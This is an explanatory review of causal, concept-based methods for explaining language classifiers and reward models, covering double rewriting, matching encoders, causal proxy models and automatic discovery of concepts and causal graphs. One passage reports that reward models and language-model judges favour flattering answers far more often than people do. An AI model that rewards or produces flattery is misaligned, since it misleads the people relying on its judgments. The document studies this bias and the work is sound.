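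Some original texts have no clear value of the concept. One chatbot asked whether a user wanted clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square, which is neither positive nor negative. After two rewrites, the question was about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues read samples to find such cases and used only datasets in which the concept was consistently well defined. They also had to tell GPT-4o to rewrite texts phrased as questions rather than answer them.

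### Tests with planted correlations

Reber and colleagues ran three experiments in which they controlled a misleading correlation. In the first, they added typos only to IMDB movie reviews that began with a vowel, and measured how much an initial vowel affected the score from the reward model FsfairX. The true effect should be close to zero. In one example, a garbled review beginning "It wsa great" scored −7.6, while a clean rewrite beginning "Great" scored −5.6, so the vowel appears to lower the score by 2.0 points. Rewriting the clean version to begin with "It" again also gave −5.6, so the estimated effect from comparing the two rewrites is 0. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the typos became more frequent, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

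The second experiment measured the effect of length on a DistilBERT classifier that recognizes positive sentiment. As the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to 0% among negative ones, the difference in averages changed greatly. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downward, and the double-rewrite estimate barely moved. The extra rewrite therefore mattered much less than it did with the typos.

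The third experiment measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores for answers from the HelpSteer dataset, while making helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, though those from double rewriting varied less. These tests support the method when the model makes the same kind of correction in both directions, but they did not introduce an error that occurs in only one direction.

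They then applied RATE to three reward models, FsfairX, NCSOFT and ArmoRM. Comparing averages gave much larger effects than RATE did for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. NCSOFT's developers had designed it to correct several of FsfairX's biases, including a preference for length. The RATE estimates suggest that the improvement was smaller than it seemed and that NCSOFT may penalize complexity as a side effect.

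Eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations, show how much estimates from single and double rewriting can differ. One is a short answer about video games, typed without capital letters. ArmoRM scored the original 0.117, GPT-4o's longer version 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite 0.147. Length appears to add 0.038 with one rewrite and 0.007 with two. Across all eight answers, the average effects are 0.019 and 0.002. Eight texts are too few for a reliable estimate, and the gap between single and double rewriting may not be due to polish alone. If the second rewrite doesn't restore the original length, the compared texts differ less in length, which also makes the effect smaller.

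The extra rewrite is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 movie reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They asked people which answer in each pair was better, then compared the majority's choices with those of reward models and language models acting as judges. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The language models chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, and people chose it about 50% of the time. RATE alone can show that a model rewards flattery, but human judgments are needed to show that the model does so more than people would.

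### Models that explain their own decisions

When the model being explained is a large language model, it can also write the counterfactual. Users then typically ask it what would have to be different for its decision to change, rather than asking it to change a named concept. They can easily check the answer by giving the edited text back to the model as a new input.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran this check on seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

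1. The model classifies a text or solves a problem.
2. It revises the text so that its answer would become a given alternative.
3. It answers the revised text.

A counterfactual is valid if the last answer is the one requested. The table shows how often counterfactuals were valid with the first two steps kept in the model's input and with them removed.

| Task | Range over the seven models, without the earlier steps | Median, without | Median, with |
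|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of movie reviews | 42–99% | 94% | 86% |
| Decisions about people, such as loans | 33–90% | 84% | 67% |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 65–88% | 82% | 94% |
| Relationship between two sentences | 23–91% | 72% | 86% |
| Income above $50,000 | 0–100% | 53% | 99% |
| School math problems | 0–13% | 4% | 54% |

In one math problem, a box of sweets ended up weighing 16 pounds. Llama 3.1 had to change the problem so that the answer would be 25. It increased the first portion from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26.

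The last column shows why the check needs to be run in a new chat. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model never gave the intended answer when it saw only its revised math problems, but it did so 86% of the time when its input still included the earlier steps, which contained that answer. A user who asks for confirmation in the same chat may therefore get agreement that is little evidence of how the model would treat the revised text alone.

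Larger models are better at rewriting a text to change their own decision about it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024. On movie reviews, the success rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Across both model families and two tasks, each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points. They also had the models list the words behind their decisions and then change only those words. These edits more closely matched the words that people had marked as evidence, but they did not consistently change more decisions, and for the three largest Qwen models they changed fewer.

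An extreme edit can change almost any decision, so a changed decision alone does not make an edit a good explanation. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured how much larger the edits were than necessary. They used descriptions with only two to four features, such as a person's age and education, and recorded each model's decision for every possible combination to find the smallest change that would alter the decision. They tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1.

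When the prompt asked only for a counterfactual, 97% of the edits to the income descriptions changed the model's decision as intended, but across all three tasks only about 3% were the smallest possible. When o3 had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases, which reveals little about where the model's decision changes. When the prompt asked for the smallest sufficient edit, the share that worked on the income task fell to 36%, because the models usually changed too little. In 30 records of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, Mayne and colleagues found no attempt to predict its own decision; the model reasoned as if another system would make it. Explicitly instructing it to predict its own decision raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

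The same two problems appear in medicine. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to make a small, plausible change to an exam question so that a specified different answer became correct. One successful change raised a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of heparin. Only 25.3% of 900 attempts met all the requirements, as judged by other language models. Among the failures, 57.3% left the answer as it was and 26.0% changed too much. Good medical knowledge did not guarantee success, since one version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly but produced valid counterfactuals for only 10.0%. These results may understate the models' ability, because the target was the first other option on the list, and for some questions there may be no small change that makes that option correct.

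In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of experiments in which they edited a prompt and measured whether a model's behavior changed. Training models to predict the outcomes made them better at predicting their own behavior, even for kinds of prompts not in the training data. But when the researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on data about each other, each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. The researchers found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behavior.

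*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behavior do help predict what they will do. It tests the explanations on existing questions that differ from the original question in a few features, rather than on edits written freely by a language model, because such edits can be irrelevant or unlike natural data.

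## Replacing the rewritten text with a match or a trained proxy

A language model that rewrites texts has to run again for every text and every concept change. Gat and colleagues look for lighter methods because this is costly and slow, and because privacy concerns can stop an organization from sending its texts to outside servers. Two alternatives, matching and causal proxy models, need counterfactual texts only during setup. Matching finds a real text that already has the new concept value. A causal proxy model is a second model that predicts what the explained model would output for the counterfactual text, without needing the text itself.

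### How much time and money matching saves

Gat and colleagues report that matching is up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting. That figure is for a batch of 100 reviews, which took 0.27 seconds with matching, 84 seconds with their T5 rewriter and 245 seconds with zero-shot ChatGPT. For a single review, matching took 0.03 seconds, about 30 times faster than T5 and 80 times faster than ChatGPT. The rewriters' times for 100 reviews are 100 times their times for one, whereas matching processed the whole batch together. Sending the requests to ChatGPT in parallel would therefore narrow the gap. Finding a review's 100 nearest matches takes no longer than finding the nearest one.

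Cost is now a weaker reason to replace rewrites with matches or a trained proxy. In 2022, Wu and colleagues paid about $50 for roughly 4,000 rewrites by GPT-3, or more than a cent each. Reber and colleagues later paid about a tenth of a cent per rewrite by GPT-4o. Running a rewriter such as T5 on the user's own machines also solves the privacy problem.

### Four kinds of text and the order between them

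The baseline that won the 2022 comparison on CEBaB picks at random among the reviews with the right concept labels. Gat and colleagues trained an encoder, a model that turns a text into a representation, to choose among them. For the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" and a change to good service, they distinguish four sets of texts:

| Set | Example | What differs from the original |
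|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | Only the service |
| Valid matches | A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service. | The service and the wording, but no other opinion |
| Wrongly edited texts | Excellent lobster and rude waiter. | The ambiance, while the service is still bad |
| Invalid matches | Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food. | Opinions of food, ambiance and noise |

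The preparation has three steps:

1. Train a classifier for each concept on labeled reviews. Use its predictions to sort the other real reviews into valid and invalid matches.
2. Have ChatGPT write up to ten counterfactuals for each training review, along with edits that change the wrong concept. Discard a counterfactual if the classifiers find that a concept other than the treated one has changed.
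3. Train the encoder repeatedly on a review and one random text from each of its four sets.

The encoder measures how similar two texts are by the cosine of the angle between their representations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Training uses a contrastive loss, which pulls some texts toward the review x and pushes others away. Let P be the texts that should be closer to x, N the texts that should be farther away, and s the similarity of each text to x:

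L(x, P, N) = −ln [ Σ_P e^(s/τ) / (Σ_P e^(s/τ) + Σ_N e^(s/τ)) ]

The constant τ is 0.1, so small differences in similarity have a large effect on the loss. Suppose the friendly-waiter version has a similarity of 0.9 to the original and the wrongly edited text has 0.8. The fraction is e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁸) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If training lowers the wrongly edited text's similarity to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.05. If that similarity were instead 0.95, higher than the friendly-waiter version's, the loss would be 0.97.

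The full loss sums six such terms, one for each pair of sets. They train the encoder to rank counterfactuals first, then valid matches, then wrongly edited texts and finally invalid matches. An ordinary encoder would probably rank wrongly edited texts above valid matches, because "Excellent lobster and rude waiter" shares nearly all its words with the original and the pizza review shares almost none. The wrongly edited text ranks above an invalid match because it preserves the diner's style.

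Style matters when the explanation concerns a single review. Suppose a classifier scores long reviews 0.10 lower than short ones. If the lobster review is short and its match is long, the estimated effect of service is 0.10 too low. These errors average out over a large pool, because CEBaB's causal graph has no link between length and the concepts, but they don't for a single review. Gat and colleagues therefore included counterfactuals in training so that the encoder would capture style as well as opinions.

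To explain a new review, the program encodes it, compares it with every candidate that has the new concept value, and takes the K most similar candidates m₁ to m_K:

ICaCE(x) ≈ (1/K) Σ [f(mₖ) − f(x)]

The encoder is trained without using the explained model f, so the same matches can be used to explain any classifier. However, each treated concept needs its own encoder.

### Errors with one match and with ten

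Gat and colleagues split 1,463 of CEBaB's reviews in half, trained on one half and used the other as the pool of candidates. The figures are average ICaCE errors over five explained models, 24 concept changes and three distance measures:

| How the method chooses a match | One match | Ten matches |
|---|---|---|
| Learned encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Predicted concept labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Pretrained encoder, no further training | 0.59 | 0.51 |
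| Encoder trained to predict the star rating | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| At random | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every method in the table, including the random one, chooses among reviews that have the new value of the treated concept. The learned encoder is the best of these methods, but rewriting had much lower errors in the same study, around 0.3.

Averaging over several matches reduces the error about as much as choosing one match well. Ten random matches have an error of 0.54, close to the 0.52 of a single learned match, because much of the error comes from the quirks of individual reviews. For the learned encoder explaining DistilBERT, the error fell up to about 20 matches and then rose, and at 100 matches it was back to its level with one. The rise means the encoder had ranked the better matches first, as intended. Gat and colleagues set the number of matches at ten arbitrarily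 and note that 20 would have worked better for their method.

Propensity score matching compares texts by their estimated probability of having the new concept value. A review's wording usually makes clear whether it praises the service, so most scores are probably close to 0 or 1 and are little help in finding similar reviews. An encoder trained on star ratings tends to find reviews with a similar rating. But the rating is a collider, and a match with good service and an unchanged rating would hide the effect the researcher wants to measure. For BERT, this encoder had larger errors than random matching in both direction and size.

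That explanation can't hold everywhere, because an encoder trained to predict the label gave the best results on the simulated benchmark LIBERTy, with an error of 0.34. Toker and colleagues did not test Gat and colleagues' learned encoder in that comparison.

### What the pool contains

When Gat and colleagues added the human-edited counterfactuals to the pool, the error of the learned encoder with one match fell from 0.52 to 0.09, well below the error of rewriting. They conclude that the method could be the best available if the pool contained the right texts, but acknowledge that nobody has such a pool in practice. The encoder nearly always picks the true counterfactual when it is in the pool, so most of the error comes from the available candidates.

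Recognizing it is an easy test, though, because a human edit repeats most of the original's words. Adding wrongly edited texts to the pool is harder, since they repeat the words too. Gat and colleagues trained versions of the encoder with parts of the method removed and tried them on all three pools. These are Euclidean errors with one match, averaged over the five explained models:

| Version of the encoder | Real reviews only | Plus true counterfactuals | Plus wrongly edited texts |
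|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Concept labels from ChatGPT, not people | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| No filtering of faulty counterfactuals | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| No counterfactuals in training | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| No valid matches in training | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| No wrongly edited texts in training | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Real reviews only in training | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

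The encoder trained on counterfactuals but not on wrongly edited texts is the best at finding true counterfactuals (0.06) and the worst at avoiding faulty ones (0.83), because it has learned to select texts with similar wording. The full method does reasonably well on both kinds of enlarged pool, and the version trained only on real reviews does almost as well.

Only the first column resembles ordinary use, and the differences there are very small. Training on real reviews alone gives 0.66, against 0.65 for the full method. The texts that ChatGPT wrote therefore added almost nothing with a pool of this size, and a user could have skipped them. Even with near-copies of the text in the pool, they lowered the error by only 0.02. In the second row, a language model's labels worked as well as human ones, which helps anyone without annotators.

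The pool was a poorer fit in Gat and colleagues' test on tweets, where every candidate was about a different subject from the tweet being explained. The learned encoder's average error was 0.59, compared with 0.62 for pretrained encoders, 0.66 for random matching and 0.39 for rewriting. With one match, the learned encoder's cosine distances for the two classifiers were 0.84 and 0.74, so it gave little information about which stance gained.

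### A second model that imitates the first

A causal proxy model doesn't need such a pool when it explains a text. Wu and colleagues start with a copy p of the explained model f and train p on pairs of a text x and an approximate counterfactual x̃. f stays fixed and supplies the target outputs.

In the input-based variant, the researcher adds a new symbol t to the end of the text, which stands for an intervention such as do(service = positive). The symbol means nothing to the model at first and gets its meaning from training. The loss is:

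L = CE(f(x), p(x)) + 3 CE(f(x̃), p(x, t))

CE is the cross-entropy between the two models' outputs, after a smoothing step that makes the less likely classes count for more. The first term trains the proxy to agree with the explained model on the original text. The second trains the proxy, when given the original text plus the symbol, to match the explained model's output for the counterfactual.

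Suppose the classifier gives the lobster review a 0.55 probability of being positive and the friendly-waiter version 0.85. The proxy then trains to output 0.55 for the lobster review alone and 0.85 for the same review followed by the symbol. Later, someone wants to explain a new review that the classifier scores at 0.40. If the proxy outputs 0.65 with the symbol added, the estimated effect of good service is 0.25:

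ICaCE(x) ≈ p(x, t) − f(x)

The hidden-state variant puts the same information inside the network. In BERT's tenth layer, Wu and colleagues reserve 192 of the 768 numbers at the first position in the text for each of CEBaB's four concepts. To make the service good, they run the proxy on some other review with good service, copy its 192 service numbers into the run on the original review, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. Training pushes the result toward f(x̃):

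L_hidden = CE(f(x̃), p(x with the service numbers of another review))

The proxy receives information about the changed service only through the copied numbers, so it can reduce this loss only by storing what matters about service in those positions. Geiger and colleagues introduced this technique, called interchange intervention training, in 2022. Steering methods search a trained model for the direction that encodes a concept, whereas here the researcher chooses the location in advance and trains the model to use it. Another loss term trains a small classifier to predict each concept's label from the 192 numbers assigned to that concept.

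### Training pairs and results on CEBaB

Wu and colleagues obtained approximate counterfactuals from two sources. One was CEBaB's human edits, which gave 19,684 training pairs. The other was ordinary reviews, paired whenever their labels differed in just one concept, which gave 74,574. These are the errors for a BERT classifier with five classes:

| Method | Training pairs | Euclidean | Cosine | Difference in norm |
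|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result on each measure | none | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Input-based proxy | ordinary reviews | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Input-based proxy | human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Hidden-state proxy | human edits | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Both variants clearly beat the 2022 methods, even though the first row combines the best scores of different methods. More data alone doesn't explain the improvement, because S-Learner, which predicts the classifier's output from the concept labels, hardly improved when it also received the human edits. Its Euclidean error fell only from 0.74 to 0.73.

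GPT-3 rewrites did almost as well as the hidden-state proxy for a RoBERTa classifier and better for an LSTM, an older kind of network. With six human-edited pairs in each prompt, GPT-3 had a Euclidean error of 0.48 for RoBERTa, compared with 0.47 for the proxy, and 0.49 for the LSTM, compared with 0.54.

The proxies trained on human edits, like T5, may have benefited from learning some of the editors' habits, because the test edits come from the same project. The proxy trained on ordinary reviews had no such advantage. It learned from the same kind of substitute that the label-matching baseline uses, but was more accurate than that baseline, whose Euclidean error for BERT is 0.81. This is probably because the same review is paired with many others in training, so the proxy learns roughly the average of the classifier's outputs for them. Using ten matches also averages the outputs, but at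 a later stage. Gat and colleagues' encoder with ten matches had errors of 0.63, 0.46 and 0.41 for BERT, almost the same as the proxy's 0.63, 0.46 and 0.39. The two studies explained different BERT classifiers, so the agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that relying on reviews by other diners limits both methods to about this accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also tested the hidden-state variant with parts removed. Removing the loss for copied numbers raised its Euclidean error for BERT from 0.45 to 0.79, close to the untrained copy's 0.80. Removing the small concept classifiers raised it only to 0.47. The tenth layer worked best for BERT and the eighth for RoBERTa. Wu and colleagues chose these layers by their scores on the test reviews, which may make this variant look slightly better than it would on new data.

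### Deploying the proxy instead of the original

A proxy also classifies reviews about as well as the model it imitates. Wu and colleagues measured this with macro-F1, which averages a score for each class that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The original RoBERTa classifier scored 0.70, and the hidden-state proxy trained on human edits scored 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest using the proxy instead of the original, so that the model making the decisions can also explain them.

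That proxy's explanations were more accurate when it explained itself, with a Euclidean error of 0.37, than when it explained RoBERTa, with an error of 0.47. Part of the improvement may come from the subtraction. If a proxy's outputs are always 0.05 lower than the original model's, p(x, t) − f(x) is also 0.05 too low. When the proxy explains itself, the calculation subtracts the proxy's own output for the original text instead of f(x), so the 0.05 cancels.

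An error of 0.37 is still far from zero, so the explanations such a model gives of its own decisions can be wrong. Similar overall scores also don't guarantee the same decision on each text, so an organization that had already tested the original model for bias would have to test the replacement too.

The hidden-state variant can also show which words matter for a concept by tracing the output back to the text through only that concept's numbers. In a review that mentioned loud music, tasteless decorations, friendly waiters and delicious pasta, "loud" stood out for noise. "Friendly" and "waiter" stood out for service, but so did "delicious", which is unrelated to service. A test of bias removal showed similar leakage between concepts. Setting the food numbers to "unknown" weakened the correlation between food opinions and predicted ratings by 57.5%, but it also changed the correlations for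 the other concepts.

### Proxies without counterfactual pairs

CEBaB is unusual in having thousands of human edits to train on. Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, propose a simpler proxy that needs none, for cases where some concepts also lack labels. It is a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the labeled concepts and from a set of "pseudo-concepts". To get these, they take the text's representation H and remove everything that the labeled concepts C can predict linearly:

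pseudo-concepts = (I − P)H, where P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

One study hid one or two of CEBaB's four concepts and compared the linear model with the input-based causal proxy. With two concepts hidden, the Euclidean errors for BERT were 1.02 for the linear model and 1.01 for the causal proxy, and the cosine distances were 0.56 and 0.60. Label matching had a Euclidean error of 1.52, almost twice its value in the original benchmark, so this study's figures are comparable only with each other.

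Gao and Chen attribute the linear model's success to the pseudo-concepts reducing the bias from hidden concepts. This is doubtful given their formula, because adding variables to a least-squares regression leaves the existing coefficients unchanged when the new variables are uncorrelated with the existing ones. If food is hidden and good food tends to accompany good service, the coefficient for service includes part of food's effect with or without pseudo-concepts. A more likely explanation is that the pseudo-concepts help the model predict the output for the particular review. That reduces the error because the estimate subtracts the classifier's real output from the linear prediction.

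Later work has tried to avoid counterfactual pairs by changing the network's design. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) presents CCW-Net, which needs neither these pairs nor a hand-specified causal model.

### What a user needs for each approach

The choice between matching and a proxy depends largely on how many models need explaining. A developer who compares five classifiers can use one set of matches for all of them and keep using it after retraining a classifier. With proxies, the developer needs five, and a new one after each retraining. Gat and colleagues regard this as a major disadvantage of proxies. But one proxy covers all the concepts in its training pairs, while learned matching needs a separate encoder for each concept.

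The choice between matching and a trained proxy may also depend on access to the model. Matching requires only the classifier's scores. The proxy's loss also uses only scores, so one could in principle train a proxy for a model behind an online service. However, Wu and colleagues started their proxy from a copy of the explained model's weights and did not test any other starting point.

Both approaches need a causal graph to determine which concepts a match or a training pair must hold fixed. Matching also needs enough candidates labeled for the treated concept. If no review in the pool combines good service with bad food, the nearest candidate will differ in food too, and the estimate will include food's effect.

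A user can catch that mistake by reading the match, which is a real text, but a proxy returns only numbers. Comparing the proxy's outputs with the explained model's on ordinary texts shows whether it imitates the model well on those texts. Even if the two agree perfectly there, the proxy's predictions for changed concepts can be wrong, and checking those predictions requires the counterfactual texts that the proxy was meant to replace.

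## Finding the concepts and their causal graph automatically

Rewriting, matching and proxies all need a list of concepts and a decision about which to hold fixed. For short restaurant reviews, CEBaB could use four concepts and assume that none influences another. It is much harder to list everything that matters in a clinical note or a movie review, let alone work out how the concepts influence one another. Researchers have therefore tried to learn the concepts, and more recently the causal links between them, from the model being explained and its texts.

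### How a wrong graph distorts an estimate

Suppose good service makes a restaurant popular, so diners complain about crowding in 70% of reviews after good service and 20% after poor service. A classifier adds 0.3 to its score for good service and subtracts 0.4 for a complaint about crowding. Crowding is a mediator, and the total effect of service on the score is 0.3 − 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.1.

A researcher who believes that crowds make waiters rude would draw the arrow the other way, from crowding to service. Crowding then looks like a confounder, so the researcher holds it fixed and reports a total effect of 0.3, three times the true one. If the classifier added only 0.1 for good service, the researcher would report +0.1 when the true total effect was −0.1. The researcher cannot tell from the reviews alone which graph is right, because service and crowding would be correlated under either.

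The epidemiology paper *Not always towards the null* gives a rule for predicting the error. If the blocked path works against the remaining ones, holding the mediator fixed exaggerates the effect or reverses its sign. If all the paths work in the same direction, the estimate is too small, as in the earlier example where good service also improved diners' opinion of the ambiance. Holding everything fixed is therefore not a safe default. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses a series of graphs to show how controlling for an additional variable can move an estimate away from the intended effect.

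A missing concept causes a different error. If nobody lists food, nobody can hold it fixed, and the estimated effect of service absorbs part of the effect of food. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, derive a limit on this error. They study how an attribute of a text affects its readers, but the same reasoning applies to a classifier's score:

|error| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

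Here σ is the typical error in predicting the score from the attribute and a summary of the rest of the text. The value of ν depends on how well that summary predicts the attribute. It is 2 if the attribute is equally likely to be present or absent for every summary, and about 4.6 if every summary makes either its presence or its absence 95% likely. The user has to guess C_Y and C_D, which measure how much the omitted information would improve the predictions of the score and the attribute, respectively. If σ is 0.1 and both guesses are 0.5, the error in the estimate is at most 0.05 when ν is 2 and 0.115 when ν is 4.6. A more detailed summary usually lowers σ but raises ν, so a longer list of concepts can make an estimate less reliable.

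### Concepts learned from hidden states

In 2023, the usual way to discover concepts was to look for directions in a model's hidden states from which its predictions could be recovered. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) showed that removing such a concept often hardly changed the prediction. Its method, HI-Concept, measures how far a representation extends along each of ten learned directions and sets small values to zero. A small network rebuilds the representation from these ten numbers, and the rest of the classifier predicts from the rebuilt version.

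Training favors directions that preserve the original predictions, allow an accurate rebuild, differ from one another and lie close to real examples. An additional term favors a high impact, which for concept cᵢ and text x is:

impact = prediction for x with cᵢ set to 0 − prediction for x with cᵢ unchanged

The impact of a concept is the average size of this difference over all texts.

Zhao and colleagues tested HI-Concept on movie reviews and news articles with three classifiers: BERT, T5 and a small network trained from scratch. HI-Concept had a higher average impact than all four alternatives in five of the six combinations of dataset and classifier. For BERT on news, its average impact was 0.058, compared with 0.044 for the best alternative and 0.029 for HI-Concept trained without the impact term. Because training directly maximizes impact, these results are stronger evidence that the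 training worked than that the concepts are the right ones.

Two other tests were more independent. In the first, four people picked up to three words they thought had caused each of 100 predictions. HI-Concept gave those words an average importance of 0.83, and ConceptSHAP gave them 0.41. This shows agreement with human intuition, which may differ from what BERT used. The second test used images in which five shapes determined the labels and ten other shapes were correlated with them to a controlled degree. As the correlation increased, HI-Concept's lead over ConceptSHAP grew from 3.3 to 6.2 points, measured by how much removing a concept hurt the recovery of predictions.

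A person still has to interpret the directions, usually from keywords. One direction for BERT had the keywords "NBA", "football" and "Yankees". HI-Concept also produces no causal graph, because Zhao and colleagues assume that the concepts don't influence one another.

### Asking a language model for concepts and arrows

Language models can propose concepts that already have names, but they are less reliable at drawing the causal arrows between them. *CausalBN-Bench* (2024) reports that the graphs they draw often contain far too many arrows and seem to be based on the variables' names. *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on apple reviews that GPT-4 had written from a known causal graph. Asked about each pair of variables, GPT-4o found all the true arrows, but only 45% of the arrows it drew were correct.

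Their own method, COAT, uses the language model only to propose concepts and label them in each text. A statistical algorithm then infers the graph from the labels, which raised the share of correct arrows to 79%. Such algorithms rely mainly on tests of conditional independence. If an apple's color and its rating vary together, but not among apples with the same taste, the algorithm draws no arrow between color and rating. These tests can also identify bad proposals. When Liu and colleagues started COAT with juiciness, which was correlated with the rating but not one of the concepts it was meant to find, the algorithm discarded it in the second round.

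COAT looks for real-world causes of a rating. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues adapted the idea in June 2026 to describe how a language model classifies texts. Their graph runs from the text to the concepts to the model's prediction, because each concept is the model's reading of the text. In CEBaB's graph, the quality of the service comes before the text because it is a fact about the visit.

### The papaya example

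Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues explain their four phases with a model that judges whether a papaya is tasty. One text reads "Today I ate a bright orange, mushy papaya."

1. **Replace the labels.** The dataset's label is "tasty", but the model predicts "not tasty", probably because it associates "mushy" with overripe fruit. The later phases use the model's prediction.
2. **Find the concepts.** The model receives small batches of texts with equal numbers from each predicted class and proposes concepts that separate the classes, such as softness, color and origin. It then labels each concept with the set of classes that the concept supports in that text. Softness supports "not tasty" here, and color supports "tasty". With two classes, a concept survives only if it supports exactly one of them in more than half of the texts. Few texts mention origin, so it drops out.
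3. **Generate chains of rewrites.** The procedure picks softness and, at random, the class "tasty". Softness does not yet support that class, so the model has to rewrite the text until it does. It writes "Today I ate a bright orange, firm papaya." The model labels the new text and accepts it, because softness now supports "tasty" and color has not changed. The next rewrite starts from the firm papaya.
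4. **Infer the graph.** An algorithm called σ-CG receives the labels and predictions for the expanded set of texts. It may draw arrows between concepts and from concepts to the prediction, but none out of the prediction.

Each original text starts a chain of 11 rounds, and each round includes one attempt to change each concept. With five concepts, one text can yield up to 55 rewrites. These rewrites include combinations that are rare in the original data, such as a firm papaya with a dull color. The algorithm needs such combinations to separate one concept's influence from another's.

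Many discovery algorithms forbid cycles. *An Explainable AI Approach to Large Language Model Assisted Causal Model Auditing* (2023) explains that under this restriction, one wrong arrow can force others to point the wrong way. σ-CG avoids this source of error by allowing cycles. But with only two concepts, conditional independence could not show whether softness influences color or the reverse.

The chains resemble Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores a large space by proposing small changes and accepting some of them. In standard MCMC, the acceptance rule ensures that the samples eventually follow a chosen distribution. The rule for papayas only checks labels, so it is unclear what population the accepted texts represent. Its limit on changes to other concepts also excludes some natural rewrites. The algorithm looks for concepts that vary together, so this limit may affect which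 arrows it draws.

### Tests on diagnoses, reviews and answers

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied the method to three models and three tasks. The models diagnosed migraine, sinusitis or influenza from 1,448 synthetic patient descriptions, judged the sentiment of 2,096 movie reviews, and chose the better of two answers to questions from Reddit. Swapping the order of the answers changed more than 30% of the choices, so they presented each pair in both orders. They also built a separate graph for each question, because the qualities that make an answer about nutrition good may not matter in an answer about programming.

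There was no true graph of a model's reasoning to compare with, and no earlier method to serve as a baseline. Instead, they checked whether a node's parents, the concepts with arrows into it, predict its value well. They fitted a logistic regression to the parents and compared it with regressions on every set of concepts that lacked at least one parent. These are the accuracies for the model's final prediction:

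| Model | Diagnosis: parents | Other sets | Sentiment: parents | Other sets | Best answer: parents | Other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The parents did better than the average alternative in every case, but this is an easy test. A graph with an arrow from every concept to the prediction would probably pass too, because each alternative would then contain fewer concepts. The graphs are also incomplete. Even with the best parents, the regression gets a third of the diagnoses wrong.

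The expanded data gave more accurate regressions than the original texts. But the test texts were expanded with the same procedure, which favors training on rewrites. The graphs also became more stable as the chains grew longer. The arrows eventually stopped changing for Gemini and Qwen, while a few kept changing for gpt-oss-20b. Stability rules out some random error, but a language model that always makes the same mistake will also produce a stable graph.

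Generating the data for Gemini cost about $540. For the other two models, the computing cost was under $5.

### What the graph describes

An arrow in such a graph could reflect the world that produced the texts, the explained model's decisions, or the tendencies of the language model that proposes the concepts and rewrites and labels the texts. Using the explained model's predictions instead of the true labels removes one influence of the world, but the original texts still contain real correlations between symptoms.

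The labels are a larger problem, because a concept's value is the set of classes it supports. If the model labels softness as supporting "not tasty" and then predicts "not tasty", part of the agreement comes from the labeling scheme. Labels such as "firm", "soft" and "not mentioned" would avoid this. Some concepts also nearly restate the answer. For movie reviews, gpt-oss-20b proposed "Recommendation" and "OverallQuality", and an arrow from either to a positive rating explains little. The symptoms found for the diagnosis task, such as fever and facial pressure, are more informative and match those in the graph used to generate the synthetic texts.

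The prompts can also create arrows in the causal graph. The rewriting prompt for diagnoses includes an example where the task is to make a headache more typical of migraine and leave other symptoms unchanged. The sample answer adds a headache that "worsens with light exposure", but sensitivity to light is a separate concept in this task. A model that follows the example will change both concepts together. The model must also choose influenza when no condition dominates, under the classification prompt, so removing a migraine symptom may lead to an influenza diagnosis because of that rule.

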